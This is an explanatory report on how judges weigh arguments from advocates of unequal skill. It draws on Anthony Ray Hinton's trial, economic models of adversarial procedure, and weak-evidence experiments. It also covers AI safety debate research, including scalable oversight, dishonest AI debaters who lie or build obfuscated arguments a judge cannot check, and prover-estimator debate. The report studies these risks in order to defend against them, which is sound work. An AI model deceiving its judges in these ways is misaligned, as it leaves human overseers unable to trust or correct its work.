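# How human judges weigh conflicting arguments of unequal quality

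## The judge's problem and how to measure success

Courts, committees and intelligence agencies often settle a question by having two people argue for opposite answers while a third listens and decides. In this report, "judge" means whoever decides, including jurors, analysts, committee members and AI models, while "court judge" means the professional on the bench. Those who argue are "advocates", each with an assigned side. One advocate usually argues better than the other but does not always have the better side, so the judge has to work out who is right from arguments whose persuasiveness depends partly on the advocates' skill.

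Anthony Ray Hinton's murder trial in Alabama went wrong in this way. In 1985 robbers shot dead the managers of two restaurants in the Birmingham area, and a third manager survived a shooting at another. The case depended on whether the bullets came from an old revolver that police found in the house Hinton shared with his mother. The state's firearms examiners said they did. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, which later represented Hinton, the prosecutor told the court that this match was the only evidence linking him to the two killings.

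Hinton's lawyer needed his own examiner. He mistakenly believed that state law still capped the fee at $500 for each killing, and he hired the only man he could find, although he thought him a poor choice. The witness was a civil engineer who knew military ordnance rather than firearms identification. The ABA Journal's *Lawyer who didn't know about permissible expert-witness fee was ineffective, SCOTUS says* recounts that under cross-examination he admitted he had struggled with the crime lab's microscope and had only one eye. The Associated Press (2015) reported that jurors chuckled at his answers. They convicted Hinton, and he went to death row.

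The defence had the better case on the bullets all along. In 2002 three leading examiners, one of them a former chief of the FBI's firearms unit, testified that they could not match the bullets to the revolver. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held that the lawyer's mistake about the money made his work constitutionally deficient, and a county court judge later ordered a new trial. Three experts from Alabama's own forensic department then concluded that the bullets from the robberies did not match each other and that nothing linked them to the gun, according to The Marshall Project's *30 Years on Death Row* (2015). Prosecutors dropped the case, and Hinton was released after 30 years. The Equal Justice Initiative writes as his counsel, but the state's own retest supports its account of the bullets, the point that decided the trial.

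### Merits, advocacy skill and argument quality

The merits of a side are how strongly all the relevant evidence and reasons support it, including any that nobody presented to the judge. In Hinton's case, a competent examiner could not match the bullets to the revolver, and this added to the merits of his side even though no juror heard it. Advocacy skill is an advocate's ability to find, select and present support for a side, whatever its merits. Hinton's lawyer fell short mainly in finding support, since funding for a better expert was available by law. Argument quality is how good a side's case looks to the judge, and it depends on both merits and skill.

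A judge sees only the quality of the arguments. A case may be weak because little supports it or because the advocate missed the support that exists, and the judge can't tell which. The jurors who chuckled were right that the engineer was a bad witness, but they couldn't know what a good witness would have told them.

A small calculation shows how much a judge can be misled when one advocate misses evidence. Suppose a dispute between A and B starts at even odds, and ten independent items of evidence bear on it. Six favour A and four favour B. Each item favouring A doubles the odds on A, and each item favouring B halves them. A judge who saw all ten would reach odds of 2⁶/2⁴, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance that A is right. But A's advocate finds only three of the six items, while B's advocate finds all four. A judge who assumes these seven items are all the evidence gets odds of 2³/2⁴,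 or 1 to 2, which is a 33% chance that A is right, despite weighing each item correctly.

A judge who knows how much each advocate usually finds can do better. Suppose A's advocate usually finds about half of the items that exist and B's finds nearly all of them. If A's advocate shows three items and B's shows four, the judge can estimate that six exist for A and four for B, which brings the odds back to 4 to 1.

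The recovery is only rough, because an advocate who finds half the items on average does not find exactly half each time. If the advocate has an even chance of finding each of A's six items, a judge who doubles whatever the advocate finds will favour A in 66% of cases, have even odds in 23%, and favour B in 11%. A judge who takes the findings at face value will favour A in 11%, have even odds in 23%, and favour B in 66%. So this crude correction helps a great deal, provided the judge's opinion of the advocate is sound. If A's advocate found three items because only three existed, the same doubling would turn true odds of 1 to 2 on A into 4 to 1, favouring the wrong side. The correction also assumes that the missing items weigh as much as those presented, which is false if advocates tend to find the strongest points first.

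### Accuracy and persuadability

The natural measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of decisions that match a known correct answer. Experimenters therefore need questions whose answers they can establish independently but the judge cannot. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used detective stories with published solutions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known developments in science and technology, across experiments with 507 people. They recorded what people believed before and after the arguments, and arranged for about half to start with the wrong general belief. Otherwise, judges who already knew the answer would appear to have learned it from the arguments.

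Many disputes have no answer key. When an appeal court splits, competent professionals have heard the same case and disagreed, and nobody can mark either camp wrong. For such questions there is a second measure, persuadability: how far a judge's decisions depend on which advocate argued a side, with the merits held constant. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, devised a version of it for AI judges of hard legal cases. Two advocates meet in n trials, with chance deciding who argues which side. If the first wins m1 times and the second m2 times, then

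p = |m1 − m2| / 2n

Because sides are assigned at random, each advocate gets the stronger side about equally often, and a judge who pays no attention to who is arguing should give each about half the wins. If one advocate wins 75 trials of 100, the score p is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. The score ranges from 0, when the two advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when the same advocate always wins. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so luck alone produces a score of about 0.04 in 100 trials, and scores from small samples need some care. The score also applies only to the pair of advocates tested, since a judge who scores near zero with two well-matched advocates may score far higher when one is much weaker.

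Where the right answer is known, the two measures fit together neatly. Take a judge's accuracy when the stronger advocate has the right side, and again when the stronger advocate has the wrong side. If the two situations are equally common, overall accuracy is the average of those figures and persuadability is half the gap between them. Some invented judges illustrate it:

| Judge | Accuracy, stronger advocate on the right side | Accuracy, stronger advocate on the wrong side | Overall accuracy | Persuadability |
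|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms a sound view independently | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Weighs the evidence but leans towards the better advocate | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Always follows the better advocate | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |

The top two rows show why a low score is ambiguous. A judge who thinks independently and one who tosses a coin both score zero, as does one who always picks the first speaker if the speaking order is random. Accuracy would tell these judges apart, but it can't be measured on a question with no known answer. Suttle and Lillis therefore added other checks, such as whether a judge keeps favouring the same party in a case regardless of who argues for it, which an independent thinker does and a guesser does not.

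The third row matters more in practice. Reporting only the 70% would hide that this judge does worse in the cases where a party is in Hinton's position. Liu and colleagues designed their experiment to detect this. They took debates over the same story and added rhetorical devices, such as needless jargon or extra length, sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. Among 369 participants, choices moved 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side had the devices, or 0.086 on the persuadability scale. The experiment used only devices that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to tricks selected for their promise rather than to ordinary advocacy.

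A high score is not always a fault either. If a better advocate for A finds the fourth, fifth and sixth items in the example above, the judge should move toward A. Suttle and Lillis make the same point about courts, arguing that a judge is bad if no argument can change their mind or if they always agree with the most convincing speaker. Persuadability is a fault when the judge responds to how polished an argument is, or fails to allow for what a weak advocate has probably missed.

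### Why AI researchers study judges

Much of the newest evidence comes from people who want to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to check. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot fully check are called scalable oversight. They remain mostly a research subject. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

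*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one of these methods, debate, along with a formal result about idealised play. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in short turns, each attacking the other's claims, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge may only need to follow an argument and recognise a flaw once somebody points it out, even if they couldn't find the answer alone.

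Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out what the second advocate contributes. In a consultancy, a single AI system argues for one assigned answer, and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced the comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right in 50% of cases. Consultancy is also close to how most people use a chatbot, with one confident source and nobody to contradict it.

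Whether any of this works depends on the judge, but almost nobody in AI was studying judges in 2019, when Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* asked psychologists and other social scientists to do so. AI systems could not yet hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as both debaters and the judge. They wanted to know how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be identified in advance, whether judging skill carries over between subjects, and whether training or teamwork improves it. They suspected that debate corrects the errors of a judge above some threshold of ability and magnifies the biases of one below it, though they called this only an intuition.

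An informal trial by Irving and Askell shows how the better case can lose even when the judge acts in good faith. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, with one expert arguing for the false answer. The layperson chose the false answer because they had misunderstood the question. The honest expert could not see what the judge was thinking and never cleared up the misunderstanding, so Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next trial.

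They expected misleading arguments to lose in debate as long as the two sides were "reasonably well matched". Unequal advocates don't meet that condition, and evidence about what happens then is scattered across several fields with very different methods.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal theory | Which assumptions about advocates and judges let the truth win | Whether real people meet the assumptions |
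| Laboratory experiments on individuals | Which features of an argument move belief, other things being equal | Whether the effects survive long cases and real stakes |
| Mock trials and written test cases | Whether the lawyer, the order of speeches or an irrelevant fact changes the decision in an otherwise identical case | How often real verdicts are wrong |
| Court records | How real outcomes vary with the lawyer or the court judge | The merits, since better lawyers may also attract better cases |
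| Studies of juries and committees | Whether discussion improves on the same people's separate votes | Whether puzzles with known answers resemble verdicts |
| Intelligence case histories | How a mistaken view survived contrary evidence | How common that is, since historians tend to pick the failures |
| Tests of analytic methods | Whether a technique improves analysts' answers on a set task | Whether it helps with secret, incomplete and deceptive material |
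| Experiments with AI advocates | Accuracy and persuadability together, with the evidence fixed and the sides swapped | Whether officials would decide as paid volunteers or AI judges do |

Courts are the hardest place to measure accuracy. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, lists controlled experiments in which jurors and court judges showed anchoring, hindsight and other biases, but warns that this work is far from a direct estimate of how often they err. In field data, researchers have found extreme differences among court judges in asylum and immigration cases, even where cases were assigned at random. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who decides, but the records don't show which court judges were right. In Hinton's case, an answer eventually came because the bullets still existed and could be tested again.

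## Theories of when opposing advocates lead a judge to the truth

Since the 1980s economists have studied when a judge can decide correctly by listening to people who only want to win, and AI researchers took up the question in 2018. Both groups build mathematical models in which each advocate tries to win and the judge follows a known rule, then work out what the judge ends up believing. Most of the encouraging results concern advocates of equal ability. Fewer deal directly with unequal advocates, but the models' assumptions usually show what would go wrong when abilities differ.

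### What a judge can learn from silence

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the judge can verify what the parties say, so the parties can withhold facts but can't invent them. Milgrom and Roberts found that a well-informed and sophisticated judge may not need competition.

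Suppose every restaurant in a town has a hygiene grade from 1 to 5 and can choose whether to display it. Restaurants with a 5 display it. Diners then know that a restaurant showing no grade has at most a 4, so restaurants with a 4 gain by displaying theirs. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade until only restaurants with a 1 display nothing, and diners learn every grade by assuming the worst about any restaurant that doesn't show one. This works only if diners know that every restaurant has a grade and wants to look clean.

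Competition can make up for a judge's lack of such knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. One side then wants to show any fact that the other wants to hide, so even a judge who takes everything at face value hears all the facts. Milgrom and Roberts found that in some other settings the judge needs both competition and scepticism.

Either way, the judge learns the fact only if someone who wants to show it has it. In Hinton's trial the two sides' interests were completely opposed, but the state had no reason to look for an examiner who disagreed with its own, and the defence had failed to find a good one. Scepticism would have made things worse, because a juror who assumed that the defence would have called a better expert if one existed would have treated the lawyer's mistake about money as evidence of guilt.

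How much a judge should infer from a side's silence therefore depends on how likely that side was to have the evidence. Hyun Song Shin developed this point in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998). The paper compares an arbitrator who hears two parties with one who investigates alone, and finds that hearing the parties is better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof well, that is, choosing which side loses when neither proves anything.

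An invented example illustrates the advantage. A and B are equally likely to be right. A's advocate discovers the truth 80% of the time and B's advocate 20% of the time, and each shows the proof only if it helps their side. Both advocates stay silent in 20% of the cases where A is right and in 80% of the cases where B is right, often because A's advocate is hiding the proof. The judge should so rule for B when neither advocate shows proof. This judge is right in 80% of the cases where A is right and in all the cases where B is right, or 90% overall. An arbitrator who investigates alone, discovers the truth half the time and otherwise guesses is right only 75% of the time.

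So unequal advocates can even help a judge who knows which of them is better informed. A judge who mistakes which one is better informed, and so rules for A after silence, is right in only 60% of cases, compared with 75% for a judge who tosses a coin after silence.

### Who finds the evidence

In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why two partisans may search harder for evidence than one neutral investigator. Suppose an organisation can't observe how hard its investigators work and can reward them only according to the decision that follows. A neutral investigator who finds a reason to choose A has moved the decision and earned a bonus. If she keeps looking, she may find an equally good reason to choose B, which would return the decision to where it started and lose her the bonus, so she does better to stop. An advocate for B has no such conflict and keeps looking.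 But advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side.

This argument assumes that both advocates can afford to search. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial trials always achieve a given level of justice at a lower social cost than inquisitorial trials, in which the state pays for and controls the whole investigation. They still concluded that an inquisitorial system may be better, because each party's wealth limits what it can spend in an adversarial trial.

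A jury can reach the right decision even if it ignores that each side selects the evidence it shows. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a civil trial in which each side pays to produce statistical evidence and shows only some of it. The jurors start out biased and mistake what they see for a random sample, but they still reach the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

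Two one-sided selections of witnesses can offset each other. Suppose 60% of potential witnesses would help A and 40% would help B. Each side interviews 100 people and calls only those who help it, so A calls 60 and B calls 40. The jury correctly concludes that 60% of witnesses favour A, although neither side presented a fair sample. But if B can afford to interview 300 people while A still interviews 100, B calls 120, and only a third of the witnesses the jury sees favour A. Froeb and Kobayashi concluded that critics may overstate the harm done by jurors' biases and simple rules of thumb, but a side that can't afford to search for witnesses is still at a disadvantage.

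The judge also cannot count on hearing both sides. Emons and Fluet (2009) modelled parties who can distort the evidence in their own favour at a cost, and found that in equilibrium the two parties never both testify. A party with evidence strongly in its favour testifies alone, and when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected, neither party testifies.

Advocates also choose how to interpret evidence that everyone can see. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, studied a court that must choose between the two parties' interpretations and can't perfectly tell which fits better. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but pays more if it does. Suppose the evidence best supports damages of $2 million, but the defendant argues for $1 million and the plaintiff for $6 million. If the court picks the plaintiff's figure only 30% of the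 time, the average award is still $2.5 million. They found that this bias favours the party with the less likely, more extreme interpretation, and that it disappears as the evidence accumulates or as the court gets better at telling good interpretations from bad ones.

### When one side searches harder

Unequal search can make one of two equally good cases look stronger. In a simple model, an advocate finds n arguments and presents only the best. Each argument's strength is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best argument then has an expected strength of n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one argument and 0.9 for nine. If both advocates find nine, both sides look better than they are by the same amount, so the selection bias cancels. If one finds nine and the other finds one, the judge sees average strengths of 0.9 and 0.5, even though the two sides have equal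 merit.

Nine of the ten arguments belong to the harder-working advocate, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the strongest. A judge who picks the stronger of the two arguments presented will therefore favour that advocate 90% of the time, which gives a persuadability score of 0.40.

Now A has the better side. A's arguments range in strength from 0 to 1, while B's reach only 0.6. The judge again picks the side with the stronger argument.

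| Arguments found for A | Arguments found for B | Judge wrongly picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 9 | 9 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9 | 54% |
| 1 | 9, and the judge allows for it | 30% |

The judge is almost never wrong when both sides search harder, but is wrong more than half the time when only the wrong side does. In the last row, the judge knows how many arguments each advocate found and scales up each advocate's best argument by (n + 1)/n, where n is that number. This doubles A's best argument and adds a ninth to B's. The adjustment removes B's advantage from extra searching, but the judge is still wrong 30% of the time because eight more arguments for A have not been found.

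When both advocates search more, the inequality between them may matter less, depending on how the judge decides. With 90 draws against 10, two sides of equal merit appear to have strengths of 0.99 and 0.91, a much smaller gap than the 0.9 and 0.5 from 9 draws against 1. But the advocate who searches more still has the stronger argument 90% of the time. More searching therefore protects a judge who responds to the size of the gap, but not one who simply picks the side with the stronger argument. The gap shrinks only because the model limits how strong an argument can be. If some arguments could be stronger than others without limit, the gap might not shrink.

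*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a decision based on each party's most favourable evidence with one based on the average of a neutral sample. The parties know more than a neutral investigator, but the investigator has no side to favour. Neither method proved better in every case.

### Lying and refuting lies

In many of these models, advocates can hide facts but can't lie. Irving and colleagues' proposal for AI debate allows lies and relies on the opponent to expose them. It rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They describe this as an empirical claim, whose truth may depend on the setting.

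Their example of counting prime numbers shows why it might be true. Suppose Alice gives a wrong total for the primes below a million. She must also say how many are in the lower half and how many are in the upper half. Because the total is wrong, either at least one of these counts is wrong or they don't add up to the total. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and a judge who could never have counted all the primes can catch the lie by checking whether that number is prime.

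Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge who can only do quick checks can verify a proof from one advocate if the proof is short enough. If two opposing advocates argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes.

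But Bob must know which half is wrong, so he needs to be able to count primes too. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that if Alice is too strong, she may tell lies that Bob can't refute. Their solution is to have two copies of the same AI system debate each other, which courts can't do with lawyers.

They also ran a small experiment in which two equally capable AI players debated before a judge that was itself a program. The judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, one player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and 74.4% when it didn't. The rules of a debate can therefore matter a great deal even when the players are equally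 capable. However, the players couldn't fake pixels, and the judge had no human weaknesses to exploit.

### Honest debaters who still lose

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked what can go wrong even with excellent debaters and an excellent judge. The judge in their model updates perfectly on each new fact but will hear only N facts from each side. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on even one more fact, the judge's conclusion can be as wrong as possible.

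Some questions are much harder to argue from one side than the other. Suppose a bridge is safe only if ten parts are sound. The debater who says it is safe must establish that all ten are, while the opponent can avoid mentioning them. If each debater has time for only nine facts, the judge can't conclude that the bridge is safe. On other questions, every new fact reverses the conclusion, so the last speaker wins. A dishonest debater can also waste the opponent's time by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater must then spend one or more turns explaining the solution.

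Time limits can mislead the judge even about simple lists of pros and cons, because equal time hurts the side with more to say. Kovařík and Carey showed that when items of evidence are independent, each debater should present their strongest items, and the judge's remaining error depends on the difference between what the two sides leave out. In the ten-item dispute described earlier, the full evidence favours A by odds of 4 to 1. If each advocate may present only four items, the judge hears four for each side and ends at even odds, even though both advocates made the best possible choices.

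Their model also implies that a debate is probably far from reliable if the speaking order strongly affects which of two excellent debaters wins. Checking this doesn't require knowing the right answer. When debaters are unequal, Kovařík and Carey expect the stronger one to win even from a worse position, and losing debaters to complicate matters deliberately in the hope of getting lucky. They base this on games such as Go and don't prove it.

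### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest debater may be unable to refute a lie even when both sides are equally skilled. Take a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method would find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but can't tell which. Suppose Alice divides each range he challenges into ten again, and one claim in ten is false each time. After three rounds of guessing, Bob will have found the flaw in only one debate in 1,000.

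In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A judge can't simply reject complicated arguments, because honest ones can be long too. The PSPACE result avoids the problem only by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power.

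*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, along with how those probabilities fit together. Alice then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until the remaining question is simple enough for a human judge. At each step Alice earns a reward only if she gets the direction of Bob's error right, and the reward is larger when his error is larger.

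In the example of the ten ranges, Bob can say that each of Alice's claims is 90% likely to be true but that they can't all be true together. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so her obfuscation hides the flaw from her too, and she can't find a probability that is badly wrong. If she picks a range at random, Bob's estimate will usually be off by only 10 percentage points, and she earns little.

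Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, which make different assumptions about the debaters' relative strength. An honest prover can win against an estimator of any strength if the prover can answer all the smaller claims and the argument is "stable". An honest estimator can limit how much a dishonest prover wins on average, even if the argument isn't stable, but needs somewhat more computing power than the prover. The computing power required rises steeply with the number of smaller claims at each step. One factor in the formula is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. The protocol therefore works best when the estimator is stronger than the prover.

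An argument is stable if small errors in its smaller claims can't cause a large error in its conclusion. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, and the protocol works well when ρ is small. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Even if a sixth of all the studies were flawed, most of the others would still support the drug, and ρ is only 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 1,000. A prover whose only argument is unstable may lose even if she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one.

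The main theorem in an earlier version of this work contained an error, which three of the authors found and fixed by changing the definition of stability. The corrected guarantees concern average rewards over many questions, so an individual debate can still produce the wrong result. They also assume that the human judge answers the final simple question correctly.

### Predictions that experiments can test

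If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the debater with the true answer should win more than half the time against an equally skilled opponent. For debate to be useful in supervising very capable AI, this advantage must also persist as both debaters improve. If it shrank steadily, that would be a bad sign even if judges were highly accurate with current systems.

Experimenters could test the effect of unequal search directly, following the best-of-n example, by letting one AI advocate choose the best of many drafts while the other must use its first. Judges' decisions should shift towards the advocate with more drafts, and accuracy should rise if both advocates get more. Telling judges how many drafts each advocate had should reduce the bias, but judges should still be less accurate than if both advocates had many drafts.

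Milgrom and Roberts's result implies that moving from consultancy to debate, which adds a second advocate, should help a judge a lot if they know little about the subject or tend to believe what they hear. It should help a well-informed and suspicious judge less.

Kovařík and Carey's model implies that honest debaters should do worst when their case has many parts that must all hold, and that longer debates should help them. Experimenters can also repeat a debate with the speaking order reversed, or record the judge's opinion after every turn. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate isn't working if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end.

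Experimenters need a different check for obfuscated arguments. They can ask an honest debater who has lost to point to the opponent's mistake. If honest debaters often know the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step, a more skilled debater of the same kind might not help, and the rules of the debate would need to change.

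## Laboratory experiments on one person hearing two sides

Psychologists study how people weigh arguments by giving one person at a time a case and changing a single part of it, such as the strength of an argument or which side speaks first. The cases are often only a few paragraphs long and little depends on the answer, but the experimenters know exactly what each person has heard. They can therefore test how much people conclude from a weak argument when a better one might exist, a judgment that the economic theories leave to the judge.

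### Three rules for combining arguments

Suppose a judge starts out neutral between A and B and scores each argument's strength from 0 to 10. The judge could add the scores, counting those for B as negative, or average them, counting the neutral starting opinion as a zero. The judge could also compare each argument with an expected standard. If the standard is 3, an argument that scores 6 gains its side 3 points, and one that scores 1 loses its side 2.

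In the table, a strong argument scores 6, a moderate one 4 and a weak one 1. Positive totals favour A.

| The judge hears | Adding | Averaging | Comparing with a standard of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument for A | 6 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Strong and moderate arguments for A | 10 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Strong and weak arguments for A | 7 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Weak argument for A alone | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Strong argument for A, weak argument for B | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |

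Adding a weak argument for A to a strong one helps A if the judge adds up the arguments' strengths, but hurts A if the judge averages them or compares each argument with a demanding standard. If the judge hears only the weak argument, averaging still moves the judge slightly towards A, while comparing it with the standard moves the judge towards B. The weak evidence effect is this drop in belief in a side after hearing a weak argument for it. Only a judge who compares arguments with a standard becomes more confident in A after hearing a weak argument for B.

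### Padding a strong argument with weak ones

*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four experiments in which everyone read arguments for one side only. In the most informative experiment, 123 young adults read a private hospital group's post promoting a yearly health check. Everyone read the strong argument that the check can detect heart disease early. Some also read three moderate arguments, such as an offer of diet tips, and others read three weak ones, such as a break from one's daily routine. On a five-point scale, average support was 3.56 with the strong argument alone, 4.07 with the moderate arguments added and 3.11 with the weak ones added.

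Weak arguments also reduced support in two of the other experiments. Three weak arguments cut support for a railway project from 3.75 to 3.47, and four cut support for renovating a swimming pool from 4.32 to 4.04, a modest effect of 0.39 standard deviations. But in the first experiment, on a cultural centre, three supposedly weak arguments raised support from 3.88 to 4.22. Readers had rated those arguments near the middle of the strength scale, so Obermaier and Koch concluded that they were moderate. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, but the health-check experiment then tested it and supported it.

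Simple adding can't explain the losses. A single rule can produce both the losses and the gains, although Obermaier and Koch call the losses averaging and the gains adding, as if people switched between rules. In the table above, a moderate argument helps and a weak one hurts under both averaging and comparison with a standard. These experiments can't distinguish those two rules because they had no comparison group that read no arguments, so it is unclear whether the weak arguments alone moved people up or down from where they started. The weak arguments also always came before the strong one, and the reverse order might produce different results.

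### When a weak case helps the other side

In *When negative evidence increases confidence*, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) ran four experiments that came closer to a judge's situation. They measured how hearing two sides of a dispute changed people's confidence. When the second case was one that people judging it separately had found weakly favourable to its side, hearing it often made people more confident that the first side was right. Neither adding nor averaging can produce this result, because under both rules even a weak reply should reduce confidence in the first side.

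McKenzie and colleagues propose that people expect each side to give a biased summary of the evidence, and so hold a case to a demanding standard before counting it in that side's favour. The standard also shifts with the strength of the opposing case, since a weak reply was more likely to backfire when the first case had been strong. A reply with some merit can therefore hurt its side. For example, if a strong opening case raises the judge's standard from 3 to 5, a reply that scores 4 hurts its side by one point instead of helping it by one.

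When people could see that the weak case was unbiased, it no longer backfired and instead moved their confidence in the intended direction. So the backfire seems to depend on both the strength of a case and what people believe about its source.

The weak evidence effect can occur without an opponent. Psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, who named the effect according to Brown University (2011), asked people how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some people first read that a bill passed by the Senate provided a $250 tax credit for buying such a car. The online post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* recounts that these people gave lower estimates than people who read nothing about the credit, although others who saw the sentence by itself rated it as evidence for more hybrid and electric cars.

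Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that people focus too much on the weak evidence and become less likely to consider other facts. For instance, someone thinking about a small tax credit may forget about fuel prices. On this account, the effect is simply a mistake and doesn't require anyone to suspect the speaker of anything. Fernbach also said that all five of the group's experiments required quick, intuitive decisions, so they are weaker evidence about a judge who has days to think.

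### What listeners expect of an advocate

People might instead reason that an advocate who had better evidence would have shown it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins tested this idea in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022), using a game in which the lengths of sticks serve as evidence. A judge must decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant wins money if the judge decides that the average is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below.

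Before judging, the 723 participants looked at a sample set of sticks measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and predicted which one each contestant would show first. About two thirds expected the strongest stick, which for the contestant arguing "longer" was the 9-inch one. Everyone then saw a stick from a new set and marked a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral.

Some participants saw only weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing "longer". Among those who had expected the strongest evidence, average belief in that contestant's side fell to 34.7. Among the rest it averaged 50.1, so the stick had almost no effect on them. An earlier run with 708 people had the same pattern.

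If people had only focused on the weak stick, the two groups should have reacted alike. The difference favours the explanation based on the advocate's motives but does not prove it, because Barnett and colleagues didn't assign the expectations. People who expect tactics may differ in other ways from people who don't, although the two groups were similarly attentive, with 89% and 86% passing the strictest check. Asking everyone beforehand about the contestants' tactics may also have prompted reasoning that a juror would not do otherwise.

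Barnett and colleagues also compared mathematical models of the answers. The best model assumed that some people reason about the advocate's motives while others take the stick at face value. But its lead over McKenzie and colleagues' demanding standard was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so the split between the two groups is better evidence than the model comparison.

### When a weak case should count against its side

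The stick game is simple enough that one can calculate what a perfect judge would believe. Suppose the contestant arguing "longer" always shows the longest stick, and it measures 6 inches. The other four must then be shorter. If lengths can take any value from 1 to 9 inches, the chance that the average is above 5 is 1 in 24, or about 4%. Participants who expected to see the strongest stick lowered their belief to about 35, which was still far too high.

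A perfect judge would be at even odds if the longest stick measured about 7.7 inches, which is also the average length of the longest of five random sticks. It is therefore rational for the judge to set a high standard, equal to what an advocate could typically show if the case were evenly balanced.

That standard depends on how many sticks the contestant could choose from. The contestant might have seen only some of the five and shown the longest of those.

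| Sticks the advocate could see | Chance that the average is above 5 inches, given a 6-inch stick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 5 | 4% |

The same stick is mild evidence for "longer" in the top row and very strong evidence against it in the bottom row. A judge who settles on 35% is too generous to a side whose advocate saw every stick and too harsh on a side whose advocate saw only one or two. Hinton's lawyer hired the only examiner he could find, so he was in much the same position as an advocate who could see one stick.

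A judge is right to count a weak case against a side if its advocate wanted to present the strongest evidence and could obtain and recognise it. The first of these conditions may not hold. An advocate may save the best point for later, so a weak opening should count less against a side than a weak case as a whole. An advocate may also avoid the strongest evidence to look impartial. Barnett and colleagues cite work by Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018) on this tactic, and suspect that some of their own participants expected it.

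Listeners can allow for a speaker's ignorance if they know about it. Barnett and colleagues describe related work by Harris and others (2013) on faint praise. Someone who says only that "James has very good handwriting" lowers the listener's opinion of James, because a speaker who knew of greater merits would have mentioned them. The effect disappears when the speaker isn't in a position to know. Jurors could in principle make the same allowance for an advocate who had no money or time to search, but at trial they rarely learn what the advocate failed to look for.

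### Hearing only one side

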